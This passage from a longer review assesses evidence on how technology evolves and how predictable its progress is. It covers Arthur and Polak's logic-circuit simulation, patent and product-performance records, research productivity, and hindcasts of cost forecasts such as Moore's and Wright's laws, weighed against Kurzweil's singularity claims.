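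Arthur and Polak's tests show how much this regularity matters. The program often failed when the difficult needs were random truth tables, and it also did worse when random tables replaced the intermediate needs. The method works best when the solution to a complex need repeats the solutions to simpler ones.

In the most informative test, Arthur and Polak removed the full adder from the list of 13 needs but left the longer adders on it. A full adder adds two binary digits and a carry from the previous column, and a chain of full adders can add numbers of any length. After this change, the program did not find even a 2-bit adder in a million steps.

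With the full adder back on the list, the program occasionally found the 2-bit adder first, because partial solutions to the full adder were useful for both. The intermediate need helped because it led the program to keep circuits it would otherwise have discarded. This supports Arthur's claim that complex technologies depend on simpler ones that were useful in their own right. Arthur and Polak point to a similar result in biology by Richard Lenski and colleagues, who found that complex features evolved only if selection had first favoured simpler functions.

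Dan Gordon, who reviewed Arthur's book in Issues in Science and Technology, dismisses this kind of "proof by simulation". He thinks such programs show only that good ingredients sometimes give pleasing results, and he guesses that this one never got much beyond 8-bit adders. It could hardly have done so on the shorter list, which contained nothing harder. But Gordon does not address the removal test, in which two versions of the same program gave very different results.

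The experiment cannot show whether real needs progress in such convenient steps, because Arthur and Polak wrote the list themselves. They would have preferred needs to arise from agents living in the artificial world, but left this out to keep the model simple.

### Bursts of invention and the order of discovery

Inventions came in clusters. Arthur describes long stretches in which almost nothing happened, followed by a key circuit and then a rush of others that used it. *Technology and Combinatorial Evolution* (Arthur, 2016) gives the example of a full adder that appeared after 32,000 steps, with 2-, 3- and 4-bit adders soon afterwards. Once the program had a circuit for OR, whose output is 1 if either input is 1, versions with three, four and five inputs also followed quickly.

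The experiment gives no rate of progress, exponential or otherwise. The timing of these bursts is measured in steps, each a round of random wiring, and nothing in the model links a step to a day or a year. The number of steps also depends heavily on the list of needs, as the adders show. Each step tests a limited number of combinations however many components exist, so the program avoids the unrealistic assumption behind the explosion in the adjacent-possible model. But real research effort changes over time, and the model contains no budgets, firms or training of engineers to determine how fast.

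Arthur and Polak averaged 20 runs and found that most circuits had few direct uses in other circuits, while a handful had dozens. The distribution roughly followed a power law, but they say the fit was far from perfect.

The order of discovery affected which components the program used to build other circuits. Negation is simpler than implication, a function whose output is 0 only when its first input is 1 and its second is 0. In some runs, though, the program found implication first and built many other circuits from it. It used implication less as negation and other simpler components became available, so the effect of the early discovery partly faded. After 250,000 steps, some complex needs were still unmet, and these differed from run to run.

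### Avalanches of obsolescence

Although the number of circuits ever invented can only rise, the number in use sometimes fell. Suppose circuit A is useful only as a part of circuit B. If the program finds a better way to do B's job without A, A drops out of use. A's own parts may then become useless too, and so may their parts. Arthur and Polak compare this to what the economist Joseph Schumpeter called gales of destruction, in which a new product ruins the trades that depended on an old one. In their example, carriage making and blacksmithing declined along with horse transport.

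Small avalanches were common and large ones rare, and their sizes approximately followed a power law. Arthur and Polak take this as a sign of self-organized criticality, the state a sandpile reaches when adding one more grain may move almost nothing or start a large slide. They add that the evidence is only suggestive because their collection of circuits was never large. The chart covers sizes from 1 to about 100, and other skewed distributions could look similar over so short a range.

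Later descriptions are less careful about the power law. Arthur's 2016 lecture states it without qualification, as does *Untamable Curiosity, Innovation, Discovery, and Bricolage* (Schuster, 2006), an editorial in the issue of *Complexity* that carried the experiment. The mechanism is easier to accept than the statistical law, since it requires only that technologies depend on one another. But it is unrealistically fast in the program, where a better circuit replaces the old one everywhere at once. People often keep using old equipment for years.

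### Later work on the model

Masaki Suyama and Kosuke Sato obtained the original program and asked whether circuits would evolve faster with more simulated agents. In their 2020 paper, *Investigation Into Open-Ended Fitness Landscape Through Evolutionary Logical Circuits*, groups of one, two, four or eight agents tried to meet 16 needs. The agents worked separately in each trial and then pooled their circuits. Suyama and Sato ran each group size 20 times, for up to 100,000 trials per run, but a memory error spoiled one of the four-agent runs.

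| Agents | Runs that met all 16 needs | Maximum attempts by all agents |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 20 | 100,000 |
| 2 | 2 of 20 | 200,000 |
| 4 | 11 of 19 | 400,000 |
| 8 | 20 of 20 | 800,000 |

Larger groups were faster, but Suyama and Sato found that the number of inventions rose less than in proportion to group size. A new circuit often needs earlier ones, and extra agents can't use a component before someone has found it. The shortfall was largest early on. By 50,000 trials, eight agents had made 400,000 attempts and finished 10 of their 20 runs, close to the result for four agents after the same number of attempts. Over a whole run, the total number of attempts mattered much more than how many agents shared them.

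Inventions accumulated in repeated S-curves, each of which flattened as the uses of a key circuit ran out. This pattern resembles Kurzweil's succession of paradigms, except that nothing made the curves add up to an exponential. Suyama and Sato noticed it only after running the simulation, and they describe it as open to debate. Cost-saving improvements to existing circuits grew more smoothly, with diminishing returns, roughly as the square root of the number of trials.

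Korhonen and Kasmire (2012), in *Adder*, object that the original program is hard to run, has a restricted set of possible needs and cannot easily represent inventors who search with some foresight. They propose a simpler model in which technologies are sums and needs are target numbers. Starting from the number 1, a random draw might give 1+1−1+1+1−1+1+1, which makes 4 from eight ones. A later draw, −4−1−1+4+4+4+4, makes 10 from a total of 42 ones. If someone then finds 1+1+1+1, 4 takes only four ones and 10 takes only 22, with no change in the design of 10. This shows how improving a component can reduce the inputs needed for everything that contains it. The modeller still chooses the target numbers.

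The model also omits the source of new building blocks. Schuster distinguishes innovation, which combines existing elements, from discovery, which adds something new such as the semiconductor, and he says the model covers only innovation. The program never captures a new natural phenomenon, although Arthur's theory requires that people do so from time to time. *Modeling of technological performance trends using design theory* (2016) similarly criticizes the model for combining finished artifacts instead of ideas and for leaving out the exchange between science and technology.

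### Creative destruction without a list of needs

*Towards a physics of evolution*, by Hanel, Kauffman and Thurner, removes the list of needs. In its model, a random table determines which pairs of products can make which others, and an equation describes how the number of products changes. The result depends sharply on the starting stock. With an average of five productive pairs for each product, the equation shows a stock of 5% of all possible products growing to only about 8%, where it stops. A stock of 7% reaches about half within ten rounds and keeps growing.

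Collapse also has a threshold. A product disappears once every pair that could make it has lost a member. If only a few products vanish at the start, most others survive because intact pairs can still make them. If more than a critical number vanish, each round of losses causes further losses until most of the products are gone.

Thurner, Klimek and Hanel (2009), in *Schumpeterian economic dynamics as a quantifiable minimum model of evolution*, call Arthur and Polak's reliance on outside needs "unsatisfactory". They add a second random table that specifies which pairs of products drive out which others. A product enters or stays if more of the existing pairs support it than oppose it. Products also appear or vanish by chance at a low rate. With 100 products and a 1 in 10,000 chance of this per product at each step, long stable periods alternate with upheavals. At 1 in 100 the system hardly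 ever settles, and at 1 in a million it eventually freezes. The pace of change therefore depends on a rate the modellers choose, much as it depends on the list of needs in the circuit experiment.

Trade data provide some evidence for the destructive mechanism outside the computer. In *Empirical confirmation of creative destruction from world trade data*, Klimek, Hausmann and Thurner (2011) examined about 800 categories of exports from 1984 to 2000. New exports tended to appear in a country in clusters, and other exports then tended to disappear within three years. They did not find that disappearances made room for new products. But exports that were new to a country usually already existed elsewhere, so these data concern the spread of industries more than invention.

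Arthur and Polak's fixed list also puts a ceiling on progress, since the program has nothing left to do once it has met every need as cheaply as possible. In Winters and Charbonneau (2025), in *Modelling the emergence of open-ended technological evolution*, needs change along with technology, and a society must pay for its search. Both are strings of 0s and 1s, and longer strings are more complex. Resources are

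R = C_S E − C_T (1 − E)

where C_S is the complexity of the needs, C_T that of the technology, and E the fit between them, from 0 to 1. If needs and technology are equally complex, a society gains resources only when the fit is better than one half.

About 98% of the runs ended because resources ran out. This figure does not estimate a real society's odds, because it averages over many settings, including some in which changes were almost random. Even at the most favorable setting, only 11.4% of runs lasted the full 10,000 generations. Growth without a visible limit required needs and technologies to adapt to each other, with enough random change to keep them from settling into a simple, stable match. In some of those runs growth accelerated, because a more complex society had more resources for further search.

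## Historical records of inventions, products and research effort

In Arthur and Polak's program, inventions came in bursts separated by long quiet stretches. Records of patents and products show how far real technology follows the same pattern, and records of research spending show how much work went into the smooth curves that Kurzweil extends.

### Combinations in US patents

*Invention as a Combinatorial Process* (Youn, Bettencourt and colleagues, 2014) uses US patents from 1790 to 2010 to measure how much of invention consists of combining technologies. Each patent carries one or more technology codes, which an examiner chooses to describe what is new in the invention. For example, code 505/160 stands for the use of superconductors above 30 kelvin in measuring and testing. There were about 161,000 codes, grouped into 474 classes. When the Patent Office creates a code, it also adds it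 to any older patents that fit, so the same set of codes covers the whole period.

Youn and colleagues treat each code as a technology and each distinct set of codes as a combination. If one patent has the code A and another has A and B, they contain two technologies and two combinations. A third patent with A and B adds nothing, while a patent with A and C adds one of each.

Over the whole period, 77% of patents had at least two codes. Nearly half of nineteenth-century patents had only one, but by 2010 that share had dropped to about 12%. Patents, codes and combinations all grew exponentially for the first 80 years. After about 1870, new codes became much rarer, while patents and combinations kept growing together. About six in every ten patents introduced a new combination and the other four reused an existing one, a ratio that hardly changed in two centuries.

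This is good evidence for Arthur's claim that most new technologies come from combining existing ones. The codes form about 13 billion possible pairs, but the patents issued by 2010 contain only about five million combinations of any size. Although many of the unused combinations are surely worthless, inventors do not seem to have been short of things to combine. That fits Weitzman's view that people's capacity to develop ideas is what limits the pace of invention.

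Inventors also did not search at random. Youn and colleagues estimate that random choice would have repeated a combination about once in 10,000 tries, but the actual rate was 40%. A few codes and combinations account for a large share of all uses, as a few circuits did in the computer experiment. Older codes had no clear advantage over newer ones, so a technology did not become a popular building block just by arriving early.

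New combinations often join technologies from the same field. Before 1930, about half of the patents with several codes had all of them in one class. The share fell to about 30% after the Second World War and has since risen back to about half. But class boundaries are a crude measure of novelty. The patent on recombinant DNA was more than a minor refinement, yet 20 of its 24 codes belong to the same class.

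The slowdown in new codes is weaker evidence than the steady supply of combinations. The record was empty in 1790, and Youn and colleagues note that inventors rushed to patent technologies that already existed, which inflated the early growth in codes. Examiners may also not yet have created codes for the newest technologies. Codes describe only what is novel in an invention. A patent must cover a single invention, so according to Youn and colleagues, engineers can patent the components of a jet engine but not the whole engine. The jet engine, Arthur's standard example of combination, would therefore not appear in the data as a combination. Many inventors never apply for a patent, and patent-office practice affects the counts, as it did in the fit that gave 2027 as the date of a singularity.

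### Steps in product performance

*Technological Evolution and Radical Innovation* (2005), by Ashish Sood and Gerard Tellis, examined how much products improve, which patents do not measure, using 14 technologies from four markets. Sood and Tellis found that performance usually rose in irregular steps, with little improvement in between, and did not follow a single S-curve.

Sood, James and colleagues (2012), in *Predicting the Path of Technological Innovation*, extended the work to 25 technologies in six markets. For each year they recorded the best performance of any product on sale, such as the light a lamp gives per watt. They estimated the typical size of a step and the typical wait between steps. The last column of the table gives the long-run doubling time these imply.

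| Technology | Introduced | Typical step | Typical wait (years) | Implied doubling time (years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incandescent lamp | 1879 | ×1.1 | 19.7 | 124 |
| Magnetic storage | 1937 | ×1.4 | 1.3 | 2.5 |
| LED lamp | 1965 | ×1.4 | 3.6 | 7.4 |
| LCD monitor | 1967 | ×1.6 | 3.3 | 4.6 |
| Optical storage | 1982 | ×3.6 | 10.8 | 5.9 |

LCD monitors and optical storage improved at fairly similar long-run rates, but optical storage improved in large steps about a decade apart. Few technologies came near the pace of Moore's law. In exponential fits to each technology, only fibre optics and wireless data transfer doubled about every eighteen months.

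Sood and colleagues found that growth rates rose with calendar time, with a correlation above 0.6, which supports Kurzweil. Part of this correlation may come from the choice of markets, because the oldest technologies in the sample are batteries and lamps, while many of the newest are digital. However, when they predicted the last five years of each series without extra explanatory variables, an exponential curve had a larger median error than both the step-and-wait model and the assumption that nothing would change.

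In *Punctuated Equilibrium in Technological Capabilities*, M'Hamdi and Jeong (2026) assembled a much larger dataset, with 1.74 million records of electronic components from the catalogues of two distributors, DigiKey and Mouser. They tracked individual capabilities, such as the clock speed of memory chips. For each year they took the level that only the top 1% of products reached, and they defined the frontier as the best such level so far. They counted a rise in the frontier of more than about 26% from one observation to the next as a substantial advance, and grouped consecutive years with such advances into one episode.

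Among 29 capabilities that M'Hamdi and Jeong selected by hand, 49 of the 63 episodes (77.8%) lasted a single year. In 73 three-year windows that began with an advance, the first year supplied an average of 79.3% of the total gain on a logarithmic scale. It would have supplied a third if progress had been even. Most products stayed well behind the frontier. In the median capability, only 1.46% of product records came within three-quarters of it.

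The paper's title refers to a theory from palaeontology, in which species stay much the same for long periods and then change quickly. The figures are weak evidence for such a specific pattern. A record can only stay level or rise, so it moves in steps even if ordinary products improve steadily, as M'Hamdi and Jeong themselves warn. Every window also starts with a large advance, which pushes up the first year's share.

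Chance alone could produce as many short episodes. In M'Hamdi and Jeong's wider sample of 204 capabilities, substantial advances occurred in about 11% of yearly observations. If every year had an independent 11% chance of an advance, about 89% of episodes would last only one year, more than the 77.8% they found in the smaller sample. The comparison is rough because the samples differ, but it suggests that large advances are simply uncommon. M'Hamdi and Jeong agree that the theory still needs testing against models of rare events and of smooth progress.

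M'Hamdi and Jeong used the 204 capabilities to test whether information about the products on sale helps predict an advance in the frontier. One model used only four facts about the frontier's history. A second model added twenty facts about the products, including the number of manufacturers and recent changes in typical specifications. They scored each model by how often it ranked a year with an advance above a year without one, where guessing would score 0.5. The larger model scored 0.042 lower on average and did worse in 15 of the 19 test years. It was also overconfident. When it gave an advance a 30 to 40% chance, one followed only 10% of the time, though there were just 40 such predictions.

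This is discouraging for anyone who hopes to predict the timing of advances from the population of existing technologies. But it is a weak test of Arthur's theory, because the model's data showed which capabilities shared a catalogue category, but not which ones depended on each other in engineering terms. The data also lacked prices and sales figures, so the model could not account for whether anyone needed a better component.

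### Jumps ahead of the trend

A 26% advance is small compared with some in the historical record. *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020), by the research group AI Impacts, surveys much larger ones and measures them in years of progress at the previous rate. If a measure has been rising by two units a year and then gains 200 units in five years, it has made a hundred years of progress in five, which counts as a jump of 95 years.

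AI Impacts examined 38 trends. Twenty contained at least one jump that put progress ten or more years ahead of the trend, and fifteen contained a jump of a hundred years or more. Many of these trends were too noisy for the jump to mean much, but ten events clearly put some measure more than a century ahead of its trend. AI Impacts had looked for trends that were likely to contain jumps, so its figures are a loose upper bound for technology in general. Even in this sample, large and clear jumps supplied only about 14% of a trend's total progress on average.

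Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, describes the ten events, which have quite different causes. Over about a thousand years, explosives had improved from roughly half the power of TNT, weight for weight, to twice. Early nuclear weapons were about 4,500 times as powerful as TNT, a jump equal to some seven thousand years of progress at the earlier rate. Engineers had captured a new phenomenon, nuclear fission. Arthur's theory includes events of this kind, but they cannot be predicted from a curve through earlier explosives. The Manhattan Project also spent far more than any previous research on explosives.

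The first non-stop flight across the Atlantic, in 1919, was about four times as fast as the best passenger liners. This was a different kind of jump, because gradual progress in speed and range produced it. Aircraft had been getting faster for years, but their speed did not count towards the Atlantic record until one could fly far enough to cross. Grace estimates that the Wright brothers' 1903 aircraft would have been only about six years ahead of the trend for ships if it had had the range.

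The size of a jump can also depend on which curve the forecaster expects. The steamship *Great Eastern* of 1858 weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship. It was some 400 years ahead of an exponential trend in the size of British warships. But the warships had been growing roughly hyperbolically, on a curve that reaches infinity in the late 1860s, and the *Great Eastern* was only 11 to 13 years ahead of that curve. Ships did not keep growing that way. The *Great Eastern* lost money for years, and Grace's impression is that nobody built a larger ship for about four decades.

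Some trends had no jump of even ten years, including the energy of particle accelerators, the strength of chess programs from 1984 to 2018, and a measure of telecommunications from 1840 to 2015 that multiplies capacity by distance. The telecommunications trend runs from the telegraph to optical fibre and resembles Kurzweil's succession of paradigms. The first transatlantic telegraph cable was part of this smooth trend, but it was a jump of about two thousand years in the speed of a short message. The cable transmitted so slowly that a ship would have delivered a text of more than about 1,400 words sooner.

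### Computing before and after the war

Computing is Kurzweil's best case for an exponential trend. He sees his plot of twentieth-century machines as one continuous acceleration that began long before the microchip. The economist William Nordhaus assembled a longer series that starts with calculation by hand. In *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing* (2007), he estimates that performance has since improved by a factor of 1.7 trillion to 76 trillion, depending on the measure, and finds a major break in the trend around the Second World War.

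An earlier version, *The Progress of Computing* (Nordhaus 2002), estimates that computing improved perhaps tenfold in the century before the war, or one doubling every thirty years, and between one and five trillion times since 1900. Nearly all of the gain since 1900 must have come after the break, which implies a doubling about every year and a half.

Nordhaus therefore agrees with Kurzweil about the scale of the improvement but describes a different growth curve. Kurzweil's doubling time of three years between 1910 and 1950 amounts to a 10,000-fold gain, far more than Nordhaus estimates for the century before the war. Some of the difference arises because Kurzweil's period includes the fast machines of the 1940s. A double exponential can also fit slow growth followed by fast growth reasonably well.

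The two shapes lead to different forecasts because the doubling time keeps shrinking under continuous acceleration but can stay constant after a single break. Kurzweil's more recent doubling time of sixteen months fits steady growth after a break better than it fits his 2001 forecast. The break also coincides with the first electronic computers, whose switches came from radio. Arthur would expect a sudden improvement to come from a component borrowed from another field in this way.

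### Lists of milestones

Kurzweil's chart of milestones from the origin of life to the Web is meant to show acceleration over a much longer period. Most of the fifteen lists behind it came from the physicist Theodore Modis, who drew the opposite conclusion from them. In *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change* (2002), Modis grouped events from thirteen lists into 28 common milestones. To measure complexity from the dates, he assumed that all the milestones were equally important, and that a milestone's importance equals the complexity it adds multiplied by the time until the next one. Under these assumptions, the sooner the next milestone follows, the more complexity a milestone added.

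Modis fitted both an exponential and a logistic curve to the result and preferred the logistic. On that curve, complexity was already growing about as fast as it ever would, and change would slow from then on. In *The Singularity Myth* (2006), he objects more generally that exponential growth in nature is the early part of an S-curve. Kurzweil accepts this only for single paradigms.

The choice of milestones is a problem for both Kurzweil and Modis. Someone has to decide whether the Web belongs on the same list as the origin of life, and whether printing and the steam engine are two milestones or parts of larger ones. Combining many lists reduces the effect of one person's taste, but the compilers are all modern people who know recent history in more detail. They also can't yet tell which recent inventions will matter in a thousand years. If they include too many, the gaps between milestones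 seem to shrink and progress seems to accelerate. Modis's forecast of a slowdown is no more reliable than Kurzweil's forecast, because it depends on the same dates and also on the strong assumption that the milestones are equally important.

### Research effort and the complexity brake

A curve of performance does not show what the improvement cost. Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb measured this in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020). They start from a simple identity:

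growth rate = research productivity × number of researchers

Sustaining exponential growth in the density of transistors on computer chips has required more and more researchers. Bloom and colleagues calculate that doubling the density now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. They count researchers by dividing firms' spending on research and development by the wages of highly skilled workers. Research productivity is the growth rate divided by the number of researchers. Because density kept growing at about 35% a year, productivity fell about 18-fold, or nearly 7% a year. On average, each two-year doubling took about 15% more researchers than the one before.

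Some of that spending went toward improving speed, power consumption and reliability rather than density, so the exact factor is uncertain. Bloom and colleagues also found falling productivity in research on crops and medicine, and they estimate that research productivity in the US economy as a whole halves about every 13 years.

The chip figures fit poorly with the version of Kurzweil's mathematical model that produces a double exponential. In that version, the growth rate of knowledge is proportional to the resources spent on computing. If research effort is a fair stand-in for those resources, an 18-fold rise should have cut the doubling time from two years to about six weeks. The doubling time stayed at about two years, so more spending kept the trend going but did not accelerate it.

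Paul Allen, the co-founder of Microsoft, and the computer scientist Mark Greaves had made a related argument in *The Singularity Isn't Near* (2011). They accepted that hardware might continue to improve but argued that a Singularity would also need much more capable software. Engineers could base this software on a detailed understanding of the human brain or devise it from scratch. Allen and Greaves expected both routes to run into what they called the complexity brake. As scientists learn more about a natural system, they need increasingly specialised knowledge and more complicated theories to make further progress, and faster computers do not remove this difficulty. They added that Kurzweil's law generalises from past rates of progress and, unlike a physical law, could stop holding.

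Kurzweil replied within days in *Don't Underestimate the Singularity* (2011). He defended the status of his law by comparing it to thermodynamics. Nobody can predict the path of one molecule in a gas, but the pressure and temperature of the whole gas follow reliable laws. He argued that the overall price and performance of information technology are likewise predictable, even though individual projects are not.

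He argued that the brain's design cannot be as complex as Allen and Greaves suppose, because the genome that specifies it holds only about 50 million bytes once repetition is removed. Much of the brain's structure must therefore be repeated many times. On software, he cited a planning problem that would have taken 82 years to solve in 1988 but took about one minute in 2003. Faster processors accounted for a factor of about 1,000, and better algorithms for a factor of about 43,000.

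The software example shows that programs can improve at least as fast as hardware, but it covers only one well-defined problem, and nobody knows how typical it is. The genome argument puts a limit on how much information specifies the brain at birth, but not on how hard that design is to understand, since even a short program can be very difficult to analyse. The argument also matters less than it did in 2011, because AI has since advanced mainly without a detailed model of the brain.

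The comparison with a gas is more persuasive as an explanation of why a trend can be regular. But molecules do not get harder to move as a gas warms up, whereas Bloom and colleagues found that chip density got harder to increase. Their evidence supports Allen and Greaves's claim that a brake exists, but it also supports Kurzweil in that growth stayed exponential for more than forty years despite the brake.

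### How uneven advances produce a smooth trend

Random variations in many small advances average out, as they do for the molecules in Kurzweil's gas or the separate cost reductions in McNerney and colleagues' model of design. Suppose that performance doubles each decade on average through three independent advances of 26% each. A typical decade could easily bring one or two more or fewer advances, so performance might rise anywhere from 1.3-fold to 3-fold. If the doubling comes from thirty advances of about 2.3% instead, the typical range narrows to between 1.8-fold and 2.3-fold. On a logarithmic chart covering several decades, progress through these smaller advances looks almost like a straight line.

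Chip density rose through many separate improvements to chip size, line width and layout. The clock speed or current rating of a single kind of component has fewer sources of improvement, so its record shows visible steps. Competition between technologies also smooths the record of a whole field. LCD monitors overtook cathode-ray tubes in 1996, fell behind for a few years, then overtook them permanently in 2001. A buyer who wanted the sharpest screen available saw steadier improvement than the supporters of either technology did.

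Averaging makes the curve smooth but does not determine its slope, which also depends on how fast research effort grows. In chips, effort rose by about 7% a year while research productivity fell by about 7% a year, so the two roughly cancelled out. If the number of researchers had stopped growing, and each doubling of density had still made the next one harder to the same degree, the growth rate would have dropped from 35% to about 21% a year after ten years and 15% after twenty. The doubling time would have lengthened from two years to more than three, and then to nearly five. A forecaster with only the earlier density figures would have seen a straight line and no sign of the coming slowdown.

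## How trend forecasts have performed on past data

Chip density shows that a trend can look straight on a logarithmic chart even when a slowdown is coming, but one case cannot show how often this happens. Forecasters can measure this by hindcasting, which means making a forecast using only the data available at a past date and comparing it with what followed. Repeating this for many technologies gives a record of typical errors.

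### Moore's law with random shocks

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, hindcast the costs of 53 technologies, from milk and beer to transistors and DNA sequencing. They use the general form of Moore's law and add an element of chance. If y is the logarithm of a technology's inflation-adjusted unit cost, then

y(t) = y(t−1) + μ + n(t)

where μ is the average yearly change and n(t) is a random shock. A μ of −0.10 means that cost falls by about 10% a year. The typical size of the shocks is the technology's volatility.

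Statisticians call this a random walk with drift, and it differs from the usual method of fitting a straight line to the logarithm of cost. With a fitted line, the forecaster expects cost to return to the line after an unusual year. In a random walk, shocks have permanent effects, so the forecast starts from the latest cost. For example, Nagy and colleagues fitted a line to the cost of solar electricity up to 2009, when a rise in material costs had pushed it above the trend, so their forecast began with a sudden drop.

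Farmer and Lafond's forecasting rule is very simple. They take the average yearly change over the last m years and extend it τ years ahead. For most of their tests m was 5, which let them make 6,391 forecasts at horizons of up to 20 years. They divided each error by the technology's own volatility, so that they could compare errors for milk with errors for transistors. In these units, the expected squared error is

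(m−1)/(m−3) × (τ + τ²/m)

The τ in the brackets comes from future shocks, which accumulate each year. The τ²/m comes from error in estimating the trend, which grows with the length of the forecast and shrinks with more past data. The fraction in front accounts for estimating the volatility from a short record.

With m = 5, the expected squared error ten years ahead is 2 × (10 + 20) = 60, so the typical error is √60, or about 7.7 units. With m = 20, the typical error is about 4.1 units. Misjudging the trend contributes two-thirds of the expected squared error when m = 5 and one-third when m = 20.

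The real errors were larger than this, with squared errors about twice what the formula predicts. Shocks in the data tend to persist, so that a year of unusually fast improvement is often followed by another. Farmer and Lafond therefore let a fraction θ of each year's shock carry over into the next year. The expected squared error becomes

(m−1)/(m−3) × A*/(1+θ²)

A* = −2θ + (1 + 2(m−1)θ/m + θ²)(τ + τ²/m)

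which reduces to the first formula when θ is zero. With θ = 0.63, the value they settled on, the typical error ten years ahead with m = 20 rises from 4.1 units to 5.5. The corrected formula is only approximate when m is as small as 5, so they checked those cases by simulating thousands of artificial datasets.

Farmer and Lafond chose 0.63 because it made the predicted errors match the real ones. Averaging separate estimates for each technology gives only about 0.25, which is too low to explain the errors. The predicted size of the errors is therefore partly fitted to the data, but the same value worked well at nearly all twenty forecast horizons. The errors for all the technologies also followed roughly the same bell-shaped distribution once they were rescaled with this formula. This is the most useful result, because it means that past forecast errors for plastics and memory chips can indicate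 how wrong a forecast for solar panels is likely to be.

Forecasts improved as they used more past data, up to m = 16, by about as much as expected if each technology's underlying rate of progress is stable. Older data would have helped less if trends had often changed direction. At horizons beyond 11 years, progress tended to be slightly slower than forecast, but few of the records are long enough to test this.

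Technologies that improve faster are also more volatile. Forecasts made ten years ahead from twenty yearly changes have a typical error of 5.5 units. The table applies this error to four technologies in the study.

| Technology | Yearly fall in log cost | Volatility | Typical error in cost | Same error in years of progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Primary aluminium | 0.02 | 0.08 | 1.6-fold | 22 |
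| Solar modules | 0.10 | 0.15 | 2.3-fold | 8 |
| Memory chips (DRAM) | 0.45 | 0.38 | 8-fold | 5 |
| Transistors | 0.50 | 0.24 | 3.7-fold | 3 |

A ten-year forecast for transistors can easily be wrong by a factor of nearly four, but transistors normally improve by that much in under three years. For aluminium, a much smaller error in cost corresponds to two decades of progress. If the trend continues, predicting when a technology will reach a given level of performance, as Kurzweil does, is therefore much safer for computing hardware than for technologies that improve slowly.

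### Solar modules, coal and nuclear power

Solar and nuclear power are about the same age. The first commercial nuclear plant opened in 1956, and solar cells were first put to practical use in 1958, on the Vanguard I satellite. Farmer and Lafond report that a watt of solar capacity cost $256 in 1956, or about $1,910 in 2013 dollars, and $0.82 in 2013, a fall by a factor of about 2,330. Over the period they studied, electricity from new American nuclear plants became two to three times as expensive. The price of coal has moved up and down by a factor of about three over 150 years, with no lasting trend.

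They do not present this as a comparison of the full cost of electricity. A solar plant also needs land, wiring and installation, whose costs have fallen more slowly than those of the modules, and storage becomes important once solar supplies a large share of power. But the trends do affect how much each technology can improve. Fuel makes up about 40% of the cost of coal power, and typical plants turn about a third of the fuel's energy into electricity. Even doubling that efficiency would only halve the fuel needed, while the cost of solar modules halves in about seven and a half years of ordinary progress.

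Farmer and Lafond used 33 yearly price changes up to 2013 to forecast that solar module prices would keep falling by about 10% a year, with a 5% chance that the price in 2030 would be at least as high as in 2013. They also considered a hypothetical competitor that cost a third as much as solar in 2013 and did not improve. Under their forecast, solar had an even chance of being cheaper than this competitor by about 2024.

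For 2026, their formula gives a median module price of 22 cents a watt in 2013 dollars, with a 95% range from about 4 cents to $1.20. Module prices have fallen by well over half since 2013, so the forecast had the direction right. But it is weaker evidence for the method than the thousands of hindcasts, because it covers only one technology and its range is so wide that almost any plausible price would fall inside it.

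An earlier solar forecast, by Nagy and colleagues, was bolder about the near future. Using data up to 2009, they expected electricity from household systems to cost 6 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2020, with a typical error range of 3 to 12 cents. They put the cost for large solar plants at about two-thirds of that, which implies roughly 4 cents. By 2014, a developer had won a contract in Dubai at 6 cents, according to Farmer and Lafond. Dubai is unusually sunny, so the contract is more a sign of how fast costs were falling there than a fair test of the average forecast.

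The forecasting method doesn't explain why solar improved and nuclear power did not. It takes each technology's past rate of improvement as given. Arthur's theory doesn't provide the rate either, since it describes both technologies as combinations of existing parts that use a natural phenomenon.

### Time against production

Nagy and colleagues tested how well six formulas would have predicted the past costs of 62 technologies. Moore's law relates cost to the date, and Wright's law relates it to cumulative production. Goddard's formula uses only annual production, to capture economies of scale. The other three either combine two of these relationships or add a one-year delay to Wright's law.

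Wright's law gave the best forecasts, but Moore's law was nearly as accurate. Goddard's formula did worse in the short term, and Moore's law did somewhat worse in the long term. The formula that combined Moore's and Wright's laws fit past data well, but its forecasts had such large and inconsistent errors that Nagy and colleagues left it out of the final comparison. More flexible formulas can easily fit noise when a record covers only ten or twenty years. Forecasting errors varied about ten times as much between technologies as between formulas.

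The comparison also favours Wright's law because its forecasts require a figure for future production, and the hindcasts used the actual figure, which a real forecaster would not have known. Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017), in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, tested 51 technologies in the same way and found that even with this help Wright's law did only slightly better. When one law's forecast was too high, the other's usually was too.

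The two laws are so close because production usually grows exponentially, which is the condition under which they coincide mathematically. Cumulative production also grows much more smoothly than annual production. If output grows by about 10% a year, the variance of yearly growth is only about a twentieth as large for cumulative production as for annual production. Cumulative production therefore rises so steadily that it is very hard to separate the effects of experience and time using past data.

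For solar modules, Lafond and colleagues obtained nearly identical forecasts from both laws, with costs falling by about 12% a year. The forecast from Wright's law assumed that cumulative production would keep growing at its past rate, or 24-fold in ten years.

The choice between Wright's law and Moore's law matters to governments. If experience causes costs to fall, a subsidy that increases production will speed up progress, whereas under Moore's law it will make no difference. Lafond and colleagues stress that the correlation between experience and cost does not show that experience lowers costs, since lower costs also lead people to buy more. They also cite studies by Funk and Magee and others in which technologies improved before much production had taken place, or kept improving exponentially when experience was not growing exponentially. These cases count against a strict version of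 Wright's law, but production could still be one of several sources of progress.

Forecasters must also decide whose production to count. *The structure of technological learning*, a study of equipment that makes hydrogen from water, compares models in which manufacturers learn from the whole world's output with models in which learning stays partly within a region or a type of design. The study finds that defensible models can give materially different costs even with the same learning rate. The hindcasts largely avoid this problem because they follow technologies with an established record.

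### Models against experts

The usual alternative to a formula is to ask experts. According to *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies*, Meng and colleagues showed in 2021 that projections from experience curves had outperformed experts' forecasts of energy costs. Experts can also be wrong in either direction. Farmer and Lafond note that forecasts of American nuclear costs were too low by a factor of about three for several decades, while *Clean technology cost projections* cites recent studies in which many projections for solar power and batteries were too pessimistic. In both cases, extending the cost trend would at least have predicted the right direction.

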